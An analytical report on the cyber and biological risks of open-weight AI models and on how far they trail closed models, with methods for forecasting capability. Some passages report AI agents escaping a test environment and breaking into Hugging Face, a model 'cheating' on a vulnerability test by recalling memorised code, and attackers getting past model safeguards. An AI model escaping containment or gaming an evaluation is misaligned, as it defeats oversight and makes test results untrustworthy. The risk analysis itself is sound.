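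People should measure a new model's benefits against the same baseline as its risks. If the model adds little danger beyond what existing open-weight models already pose, many of its benefits are probably small additions too.

### The case for open release

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that bans on open models are impossible to implement. Training a model close to the frontier costs fairly little compared with running one for many customers. If the United States banned open models above some size, he expects another country would train and publish them, and Americans would use them with less oversight. He also expects governments and other institutions to want open models because they won't accept one or a few companies controlling such powerful tools.

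Download figures support part of this. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the US think tank Manhattan Institute, cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American ones 36.5%. A US ban on publishing open-weight models would not affect the Chinese ones. The institute proposes that American developers commit to regular open-weight releases, each after an independent risk evaluation, in exchange for legal permission to cooperate on security.

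Lambert's argument is strong against a ban by one country, but less persuasive against delay or against asking the few developers near the frontier to hold back a particular model.

He also claimed, more boldly, that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April 2026. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed. He expected more incidents, with risk accelerating rather than jumping suddenly. "Black October" followed, a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but admits he is nervous about it, and says that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't already expecting a difficult period.

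His evidence doesn't really test what would have happened in April. By August, defenders had spent months working with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say this work uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A quiet September could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the defenders' head start worked. Black October doesn't settle the matter either, since a vulnerability disclosure may come from a defender and doesn't show which model found the flaw.

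Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open-weight models help defenders, and he cites an attack on his own company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. Delangue argues that systems which stop one attack can later stop millions more.

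In this case, a closed model plainly didn't work as well. Analysing an attack can look much like planning one, and a safeguard that blocks both will fail defenders when they are in a hurry. Closed developers could fix some of this by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mozilla, but that helps only the organisations they choose. Delangue's company depends on developers publishing weights, which gives him a commercial interest in the argument but doesn't make the example less real.

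### The case against

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

SaferAI's tests support Papadatos's view that safeguards matter as much as capability. It judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it. Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 for much the same behaviour. A model that helps everyone who asks will help both hospitals and criminal gangs, and Papadatos argues that the gangs will make use of it sooner.

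Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August 2026 that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post linked to the launch page of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Brockman was in an awkward position to give this warning, because OpenAI competes with Z.AI and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

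The available evidence was also against Brockman's warning at first. In July, the US and UK testing institutes had tested Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. But two months later, Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark were much closer to those of Anthropic's own restricted model. CAISI, which does not sell models, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Brockman's warning looks better supported now than when he gave it, and evidence about one open-weight model apparently goes out of date when the next is released.

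### The Firefox test

On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI published a test that came closer to a real attack than most benchmarks do. Software companies often make a security fix visible in public code before users receive the update, and Epoch tested whether an AI model could exploit that delay.

GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox releases it was tested on, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, says that each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours and that the releases dated from 17 September to 26 October. Each exploit also relied on an undisclosed flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

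A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, though that doesn't prove Chrome is safe. In a different test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into an exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

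Closed models could already do this kind of work. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself when Anthropic tested it on 18 recent Firefox fixes. When Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its publicly available models, they also built some, but fewer. The two tests differ too much to rank the models by them.

An ordinary attacker could not have used those closed models in the same way. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, and the public Claude models have safeguards. A jailbreak of some other closed model would have had to keep working for up to two days without the developer noticing. So the Firefox test is good evidence that GLM-5.3 gave many attackers a new capability, though it added nothing for someone with unrestricted access to the best closed models.

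It was still a laboratory test with no victims. Lambert points out that a criminal who finds an exploit also has to set up the page and get people to visit it. Defenders can also respond. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes Mozilla's plan to spread out fixes for different layers of the browser's defences, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the next.

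### The attacks in 14 countries

On the same day, the security company CrowdStrike reported evidence from real attacks by Vapor Panda, its name for a spying group linked to China. On 17 October the group began using ARTEX, a program that gives language models hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that over 11 days the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence firms. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

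The number of successful attacks depends on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

The AI seems to have added speed and breadth more than new kinds of attack. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The agents used familiar techniques, and a human operator stepped in with instructions at important points. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that such tools will let small teams attack many targets at once.

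CrowdStrike watched an attack as it happened, with no comparison case, so its report can't establish how many organisations Vapor Panda would have reached without AI. The report's best evidence is that the group's range of targets grew at the same time as its first known use of AI tools.

The attackers who used DeepSeek might well have succeeded with a closed model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that, according to the framework's documentation, ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told reporters that one group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a technology company's systems, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, so attackers' use of DeepSeek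 doesn't prove that they needed its weights.

TeamT5 says DeepSeek is popular with hackers because it is fairly powerful, cheap and rarely refuses requests. Hackers also want Western models, but getting past their safeguards takes much more effort. So without DeepSeek, Vapor Panda could probably still have run a similar campaign, but with more trouble and fewer targets. Some of the marginal risk comes from the missing safeguards and the low price, and would exist even if DeepSeek offered the model only as a service.

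Price may also explain why attackers don't always choose the most capable open-weight model. As of August, TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $360 to $2,000 at GLM-5.3's advertised prices, depending on how much of the text was repeated. A forecaster who looks only at the top benchmark score could therefore miss a cheaper model that does more damage.

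The marginal risk of a model can also grow after its release. New software like ARTEX makes every suitable model already released more useful to attackers. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because people misused it, but copies still circulate, as copies of a withdrawn model's weights would.

### Biology

Much less is known about biology. The natural baseline is a person with an internet connection. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation used this baseline in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) and found that teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot and the internet produced plans that were not measurably more viable than those of teams with the internet alone. That result is reassuring about the chatbots of 2023, but models have improved greatly since then.

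Later evidence mostly concerns test scores and refusals. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss suggested a small marginal risk compared with the open-weight models available in August 2025. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking, and that it refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models in its comparison. These results suggest that an open-weight model will answer questions that a well-guarded closed model won't. They don't establish whether the answers would help anyone make more progress in a laboratory, where practical skill and materials also matter.

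Some people in the industry expect the danger to grow. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, who said in November 2026 that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do real harm.

Forecasters can check their estimates of hacking risk against a steady flow of incidents and correct them before the next release. Biological attacks are rare, and a single one could be catastrophic, so an estimate of marginal risk in biology has to rest on tests done beforehand. The most useful tests would compare people using the new open-weight model with people using only what they already had.

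## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If open-weight models usually take six months to catch up with closed ones, then in six months anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as today's best closed one. The lag is therefore an obvious starting point for a forecast, but estimates of it range from three to ten months, partly because they use different measures.

### Putting many tests on one scale

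To say when one model matched another, a forecaster needs a measure that covers more than one benchmark. CAISI builds its capability index with item response theory, a method from psychology for grading students and exam questions together. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

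This is the logistic function. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and the chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies them by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets the scale so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as NIST (2026) explains in its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment. A gain of 200 points therefore multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.2. If a model starts with a 50% chance of success, its odds rise from 1 to 1 to 3.2 to 1, and its chance rises to 3.2/4.2, or 76%.

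| Chance before | After a gain of 200 points | After a gain of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, each with a margin of just under 30 points either way. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time.

The last row of the table shows why easy tests hide progress. A model that already solves 90% of tasks can multiply its odds by ten and gain only nine percentage points. Epoch AI says this caused confusion about Claude Mythos Preview, because many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores. The two models' difference in exploit-building became clear only on harder tests such as ExploitBench.

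New tests have the opposite problem, since older models fail nearly all of them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that it is a mistake to compare models across several years using one fixed set. An index avoids this by linking old and new tests through models tested on both. The further apart two models are in time, the more their comparison depends on those links.

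### Two ways of counting the months

For any level of capability,

lag = date an open-weight model first reached it − date a closed model first reached it

The backward-looking lag applies this formula to the level of the best open-weight model so far. It measures how long closed models had been at that level when an open-weight model reached it, and testers can calculate it as soon as they have tested the open-weight model. The forward-looking lag applies the same formula to the level of today's best closed model, so nobody knows it until an open-weight model reaches that level. Forecasters need the forward-looking lag, but nearly all published estimates are backward-looking.

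The gap in months and the gap in index points can imply different lags because open and closed models don't both improve steadily and at the same pace. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points on its index. It compares those 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap therefore looks like four months by the first measure and more than eight by the second.

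Both can be right, because closed models sometimes jump ahead soon after an open-weight model has caught up with their predecessors. The open-weight model has then matched a closed model only four months old, but it needs much more than four months of ordinary progress to match the newest one. Moonshot's models gained 3.4 points between Kimi K2.5 in January and Kimi K2.6 in April. At that pace, closing an 8-point gap would take about six and a half months. This is a crude estimate from two models, but it suggests that a forecaster who adds four months to today's date will often be too early.

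Even the backward-looking lag depends on whether it is measured from the release of the last closed model that the open model overtook or the first closed model that scored above it. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If those two were consecutive steps in the progress of closed models, K2.6's lag was eight months by the first measure and five by the second. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both closed models and GPT-5.5, though some of that uncertainty probably affects all the scores alike.

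The lag also depends on when it is measured. An open-weight model that is four months behind on its release day will be six months behind two months later if nobody has released a better open model. Estimates made on release days are therefore lower than averages over a whole year.

### The estimates side by side

Epoch also keeps an index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses it to estimate that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The table lists this estimate with the other main ones.

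| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
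| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| DeepSeek | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3–6 |

These estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI's fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's rose by a month. Epoch also estimates that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general, whereas CAISI's estimate of the gap in hacking is half its estimate of the general gap, though for a later model from a different company.

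### Why CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about the same model

Estimates of how far a single model trails closed ones differ most for V4 Pro. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's published benchmark results as showing that V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, longer than its results implied. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

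CAISI and DeepSeek used different benchmarks. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on public science tests and slightly better on all three mathematics tests. It scored lower on three others: 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, 44% against 60% on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, and 32% against 46% on hacking exercises. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are semi-private, meaning a few outside parties may have seen them, and PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test.

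CAISI's results give only weak evidence that DeepSeek's model had seen the public benchmark questions in training, or that DeepSeek had tuned it to do well on them. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and 44% on PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, showed a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may therefore simply be harder, in a way that separates the largest models from the rest.

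Memorised material affects some test results. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Memorisation therefore makes public tests less reliable for both open and closed models, but it biases the measured lag only if one group memorises more than the other.

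CAISI took sensible precautions by committing to its benchmarks before seeing the results, giving every model the same tools and budgets, and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running V4 Pro properly. Its method is still open to criticism. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench. CAISI also weights its five subject areas equally, although hacking and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark in the V4 Pro results. Those two benchmarks therefore carry two-fifths of the total weight, and V4 Pro did badly on both. For hacking, CAISI tested V4 Pro on only a sample of the exercises and used its statistical model to estimate the rest.

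A more fundamental problem is that the formula gives each model a single ability level across all subjects. V4 Pro was at least as good as Opus 4.6 at mathematics and clearly worse at rewriting software, so "eight months behind" describes neither result. The figure is a fair summary for someone who cares equally about CAISI's five subjects, but much less useful to someone worried about one of them.

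### Which closed models count

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch compares closed models with open-weight ones. The results have been similar because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. But Alibaba has kept some of its best models API-only, and if other Chinese companies did the same, the American lead over China could shrink while open-weight models fell further behind closed ones.

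CAISI also counts only publicly released models in its general comparison, which leaves out Mythos Preview. Suppose a restricted model reaches some level in April, a public closed model in June and an open-weight model in August. The lag is four months if the restricted model counts and two if it doesn't. Forecasters interested in preparation time should count the restricted model, because approved defenders can start using it in April to find flaws. AISI treats the lag as preparation time.

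Closed developers also have finished models that they haven't announced. Counting from the day those models first worked would make the lag longer, but outsiders rarely know that date. There can also be a delay, though a smaller one, between an open-weight model's announcement and its release. When Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in August, it said the public release would follow in about two weeks, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The announcement date is better for judging Z.ai's technical progress, and the release date is better for judging risk.

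The lag can disappear when open-weight models are compared with a weak set of closed ones. The Israeli firm A Security built new web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, a difference of one vulnerability in 14. The result is good evidence against the idea that Chinese models do well only on familiar questions. It doesn't show that open-weight models had caught up with the best closed ones, because the OpenAI model that the magazine names is GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 models by then.

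### AISI's two kinds of hacking test

AISI's July 2026 study gives the most useful of these estimates for hacking because it tests short tasks and long attacks separately. Its 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding software flaws, taking programs apart and breaking encryption. Eighteen are tasks that a technical person without a security background could usually solve, 25 are for people with one to three years' experience, 19 are for people with up to ten years, and 8 are for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

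On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

The long attacks ran on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with vulnerabilities built in. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about as far along as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and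 hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI's estimate runs from four to seven months mostly because open-weight models were closer to closed ones on short tasks than on cyber ranges, where attacks require a long plan. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. The ranges also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

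An attacker who waits for the open-weight model also pays less. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was far wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and V4 Pro, at $0.28. These figures assume the developers' advertised prices, and the Claude models are expensive. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

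AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder points out that on the same range, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, nearly complete the attack. The open-weight model got only a third of the way through, so a seven-month lag can still mean a large gap in capability.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

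The lag also varies widely within hacking. Open-weight models caught up much sooner at finding software flaws than at turning them into working attacks. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, described GLM-5.2 as roughly on par with Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show the same pattern. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm them, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where models build attacks, Mythos 5 led by 78.0% to 54.4%. In a timed test of the same skill, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, so the closed model's lead grew with more time. Nobody had independently verified these results when Z.ai published them, but Z.ai had little reason to exaggerate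 a rival's lead.

An open-weight model described in a headline as "matching Mythos" may therefore find flaws as well as Mythos does but be worse at exploiting them. Exploitation usually matters more for estimating what attackers can do.

### Using the lag to forecast Mythos-level hacking

Mythos Preview is a good test case because Anthropic announced it as a large advance, which gave open-weight models a clear target. The simplest forecast of when they will match it adds the lag to April 2026.

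| Lag used | Forecast date for an open-weight match | Was the estimate public by early May 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier 3 months | July 2026 | Yes |
| DeepSeek's 3–6 months | July–October 2026 | Yes |
| CAISI's 8 months | December 2026 | Yes |
| AISI's 4–7 months | August–November 2026 | No |
| AISI's 6–10 months for 2025 models | October 2026–February 2027 | No |
| Barry's 6–7 months | October–November 2026 | No |

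Only the first three could have served as forecasts at the time. Epoch's newer figure of four months would give a forecast of August. CAISI's four-month figure for GLM-5.3 would too, but it can't count as a prediction because it comes from the model whose arrival is being forecast.

GLM-5.3 appeared in August. In Anthropic's tests it built nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview (50 against 56), and in September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with comparable abilities had arrived. If that counts as a match, the lag was four months. On that basis, Epoch's estimate of three months was slightly too short, DeepSeek's range included the actual lag, and CAISI's estimate of eight months was twice too long. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, is consistent with this interpretation.

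Barry's result suggests a longer lag. Six to seven months before August is January or February, which puts GLM-5.3 level with Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview. Irregular's tests also suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But Help Net Security reports that it was following a progression Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

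Whether open-weight models trail by four months or by six or seven matters here because closed models advanced sharply in between. AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest advances it had seen since it began testing. An open-weight model that matches February's closed models is therefore a much smaller threat than one that matches April's.

The best explanation is probably that GLM-5.3 caught up on building exploits before it caught up on hacking as a whole. Anthropic tested the skill Mythos Preview had become known for, while Barry's index covers a wider set of tests. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes GLM-5.3's success against Firefox in October, which also involved exploits. So the forecast should have specified which test it meant. Even "builds as many exploits as Mythos Preview" would strictly have resolved as no,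 because GLM-5.3 built 50 and Mythos Preview built 56.

In November, the evaluation company Vals tested models' ability to break into two simulated networks. One belonged to a company with a public website, and the other was one that a model had to break into to reach a second organisation. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed an average of 81% of objectives across the two tests, compared with 73% for DeepSeek's open-weight model. In the harder network, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. If the averages weight both networks equally, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the easier one, at about 78% to 75%.

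The odds of success at 27 out of 31 are about 3.2 times those at 21 out of 31, which would be about 200 points on CAISI's scale. This comparison is rough because the formula treats tasks as independent, while the steps of an attack depend on one another. The Vals results show that in November an open-weight model was close to a newer restricted model on one network and clearly behind on the harder one. It cost $2 to $3 an attempt, compared with $17 to $46 for the restricted model. Converting these results into months would require running older closed models through the same networks.

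### Two forecasts that people made

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, said that such capabilities would spread within six to 24 months, or between October 2026 and April 2028. By Anthropic's later account, GLM-5.3 reached them in August 2026, two months before that period began. GLM-5.3 had not fully reached them by Barry's index that month, so Graham's range was still possible.

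Graham's statement was useful for warning defenders to prepare within months, but it is less useful as a forecast. Its range of 18 months had no probabilities attached, so it could hardly be wrong except by predicting too slow a pace, which it did on the narrower test.

An extrapolation from June 2026 was bolder and had the gap reaching zero on 3 December 2026. The exact date makes the forecast easy to check, but a straight line is a poor model of a lag. Extended by another month, the same line would put open-weight models ahead of closed ones, which a shrinking lag does not imply. Developers of open-weight models can learn from existing closed models, but this helps them much less in taking the lead than in following.

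The date is also very sensitive to the underlying estimates. AISI's estimates of the gap fell from 6–10 months for models released around the middle of 2025 to 4–7 months for models released about a year later. A line from the top of the first range to the bottom of the second reaches zero in early 2027. A line through the midpoints reaches zero in late 2028, and one from the bottom of the first range to the top of the second never reaches it. These data are far too rough to support a forecast of a particular day in December.

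Evidence from the autumn also counted against the December date. Barry still found a gap of six to seven months in October, and in November DeepSeek was six objectives short on the harder network in the Vals test. Some tests, such as A Security's, already showed no gap or an open-weight lead, so the date had some support. But a gap of several months was the better forecast for broad measures of hacking, especially long attacks.

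## Predicting a model's capability from its developer's earlier releases

The lag describes the best open-weight models at a given date, but open-weight models from different developers can differ widely in capability. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on 4 June 2026, scored 143 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released twelve days later, scored 152. The best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals nearly eight months of progress at the frontier. A forecaster who knows which developer is about to release a model can use that developer's earlier releases to narrow the forecast.

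### Four methods

| Method | Formula | What an outsider has before release |
|---|---|---|
| No change | next score = last score | Everything |
| The developer's trend | score = a + b × release date | Earlier scores and dates, but only a guess at the next date |
| Training compute | score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) | Estimates for earlier models, but usually only hints about the new one |
| Two steps | general score = a + b × release date (or log₁₀ of compute), then benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × general score)) | As for the trend or compute method, plus other models' results on the benchmark |

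The forecaster chooses the constants a, b, c and d so that the formula fits earlier results as closely as possible.

A forecast of "no change" is nearly always too low for a developer's main model, because companies rarely publish a successor that is worse. It is still worth calculating as a baseline, since a more elaborate method that is no more accurate isn't worth the effort. The trend method assumes that the developer's models keep improving at the same pace. At the frontier's pace, an error of one month in the release date changes this forecast by only about one point.

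Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. Because the prediction uses the logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Developers who disclose their parameter and token counts normally do so when they publish the weights. Before then, outsiders have to guess the counts from the developer's chip supply or from rumours.

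The two-step method predicts a model's score on one particular test, such as a hacking benchmark. A developer may have only one or two earlier results on that test, which is too few for a trend. The first step therefore predicts the model's general score, for which the record is longer. The second step uses the results of all other developers' models on the test to convert that general score into a test score. Epoch's index can serve as the general score, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the statistics behind it.

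Each benchmark needs its own curve. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini solved 78% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% of FrontierMath, which is much harder. GPT-5 nano, about three index points lower, solved 8% of FrontierMath. Those two FrontierMath scores imply that d is about 0.3. With that value, a modest error in forecasting the general score can produce a large error on one benchmark. If the general score is three points off, the forecast would be 29% or 71% for a model that really scores 50%.

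### Developers differ in what they get from their compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the main evidence for forecasting each developer separately. It condenses benchmark results for about 100 public models into a few measures of general ability. One measure accounted for around 80% of the variation in scores, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

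Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, which one developer builds in the same way at different sizes, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. But some families gained much more ability than others from the same compute. After accounting for a model's general ability, they found that its family mattered little for predicting its benchmark scores. So a forecaster can use the same curve for every family to predict benchmark scores from ability, but needs separate constants for each family to predict ability from compute.

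A developer's earlier releases are most useful for predicting a large model when they include smaller models from the same family. Sloth, a method by Polo and colleagues (2024), requires at least one tested model from the new family, so forecasters benefit when a developer releases the small version first. Predicting the next family is harder. Pimpale and colleagues point out that a line fitted to one family does not account for later advances in training methods and will therefore underestimate future models.

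### A test of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods of predicting benchmark scores. They started from either release date or compute, and predicted the scores either directly or by first predicting a general score. The general score was either Ruan and colleagues' main ability measure or the rating that models earn from users' votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena).

They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by date into four groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for models that were the best of their time. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

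| General score used | Predicting from release date | Predicting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Main ability measure | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasts based on release date improved by a quarter to a third when the date was used to predict a general capability score, and that score was then used to predict the specific capability. In both versions of this two-step method, release date also gave better forecasts than compute, probably because a later date reflects both larger training runs and better methods. This helps outsiders, who can usually estimate a model's release date but often can't estimate its compute.

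But release dates predict scores well only for leading models. When the team predicted scores for all the models, including small and weak ones, the typical error was 14.6 points using the date alone and 10.2 using compute. A forecaster can reasonably use the date for a developer's flagship, but not for a small model released the same week.

The evidence is thin because there are few frontier models and some of the test periods were only two months long, so the study can't establish how well the methods work a year ahead. It also tested predictions of the best model from any company, which are easier than predictions of one company's next model because other companies can still advance when one has bad luck.

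### The forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts in early 2025, using release date to predict Chatbot Arena rating and that rating to predict benchmark scores. They made a low forecast for models with simple tools and a high one based on the best published results. The gap between the two was already large on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the team's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

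For January 2026, they predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified of 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best tools. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, since Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest results published by January. The 54% forecast looks too low, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and the small GPT-5.4 mini, which are not frontier models, both scored over 70% in CAISI's tests in spring 2026, though CAISI used different tools.

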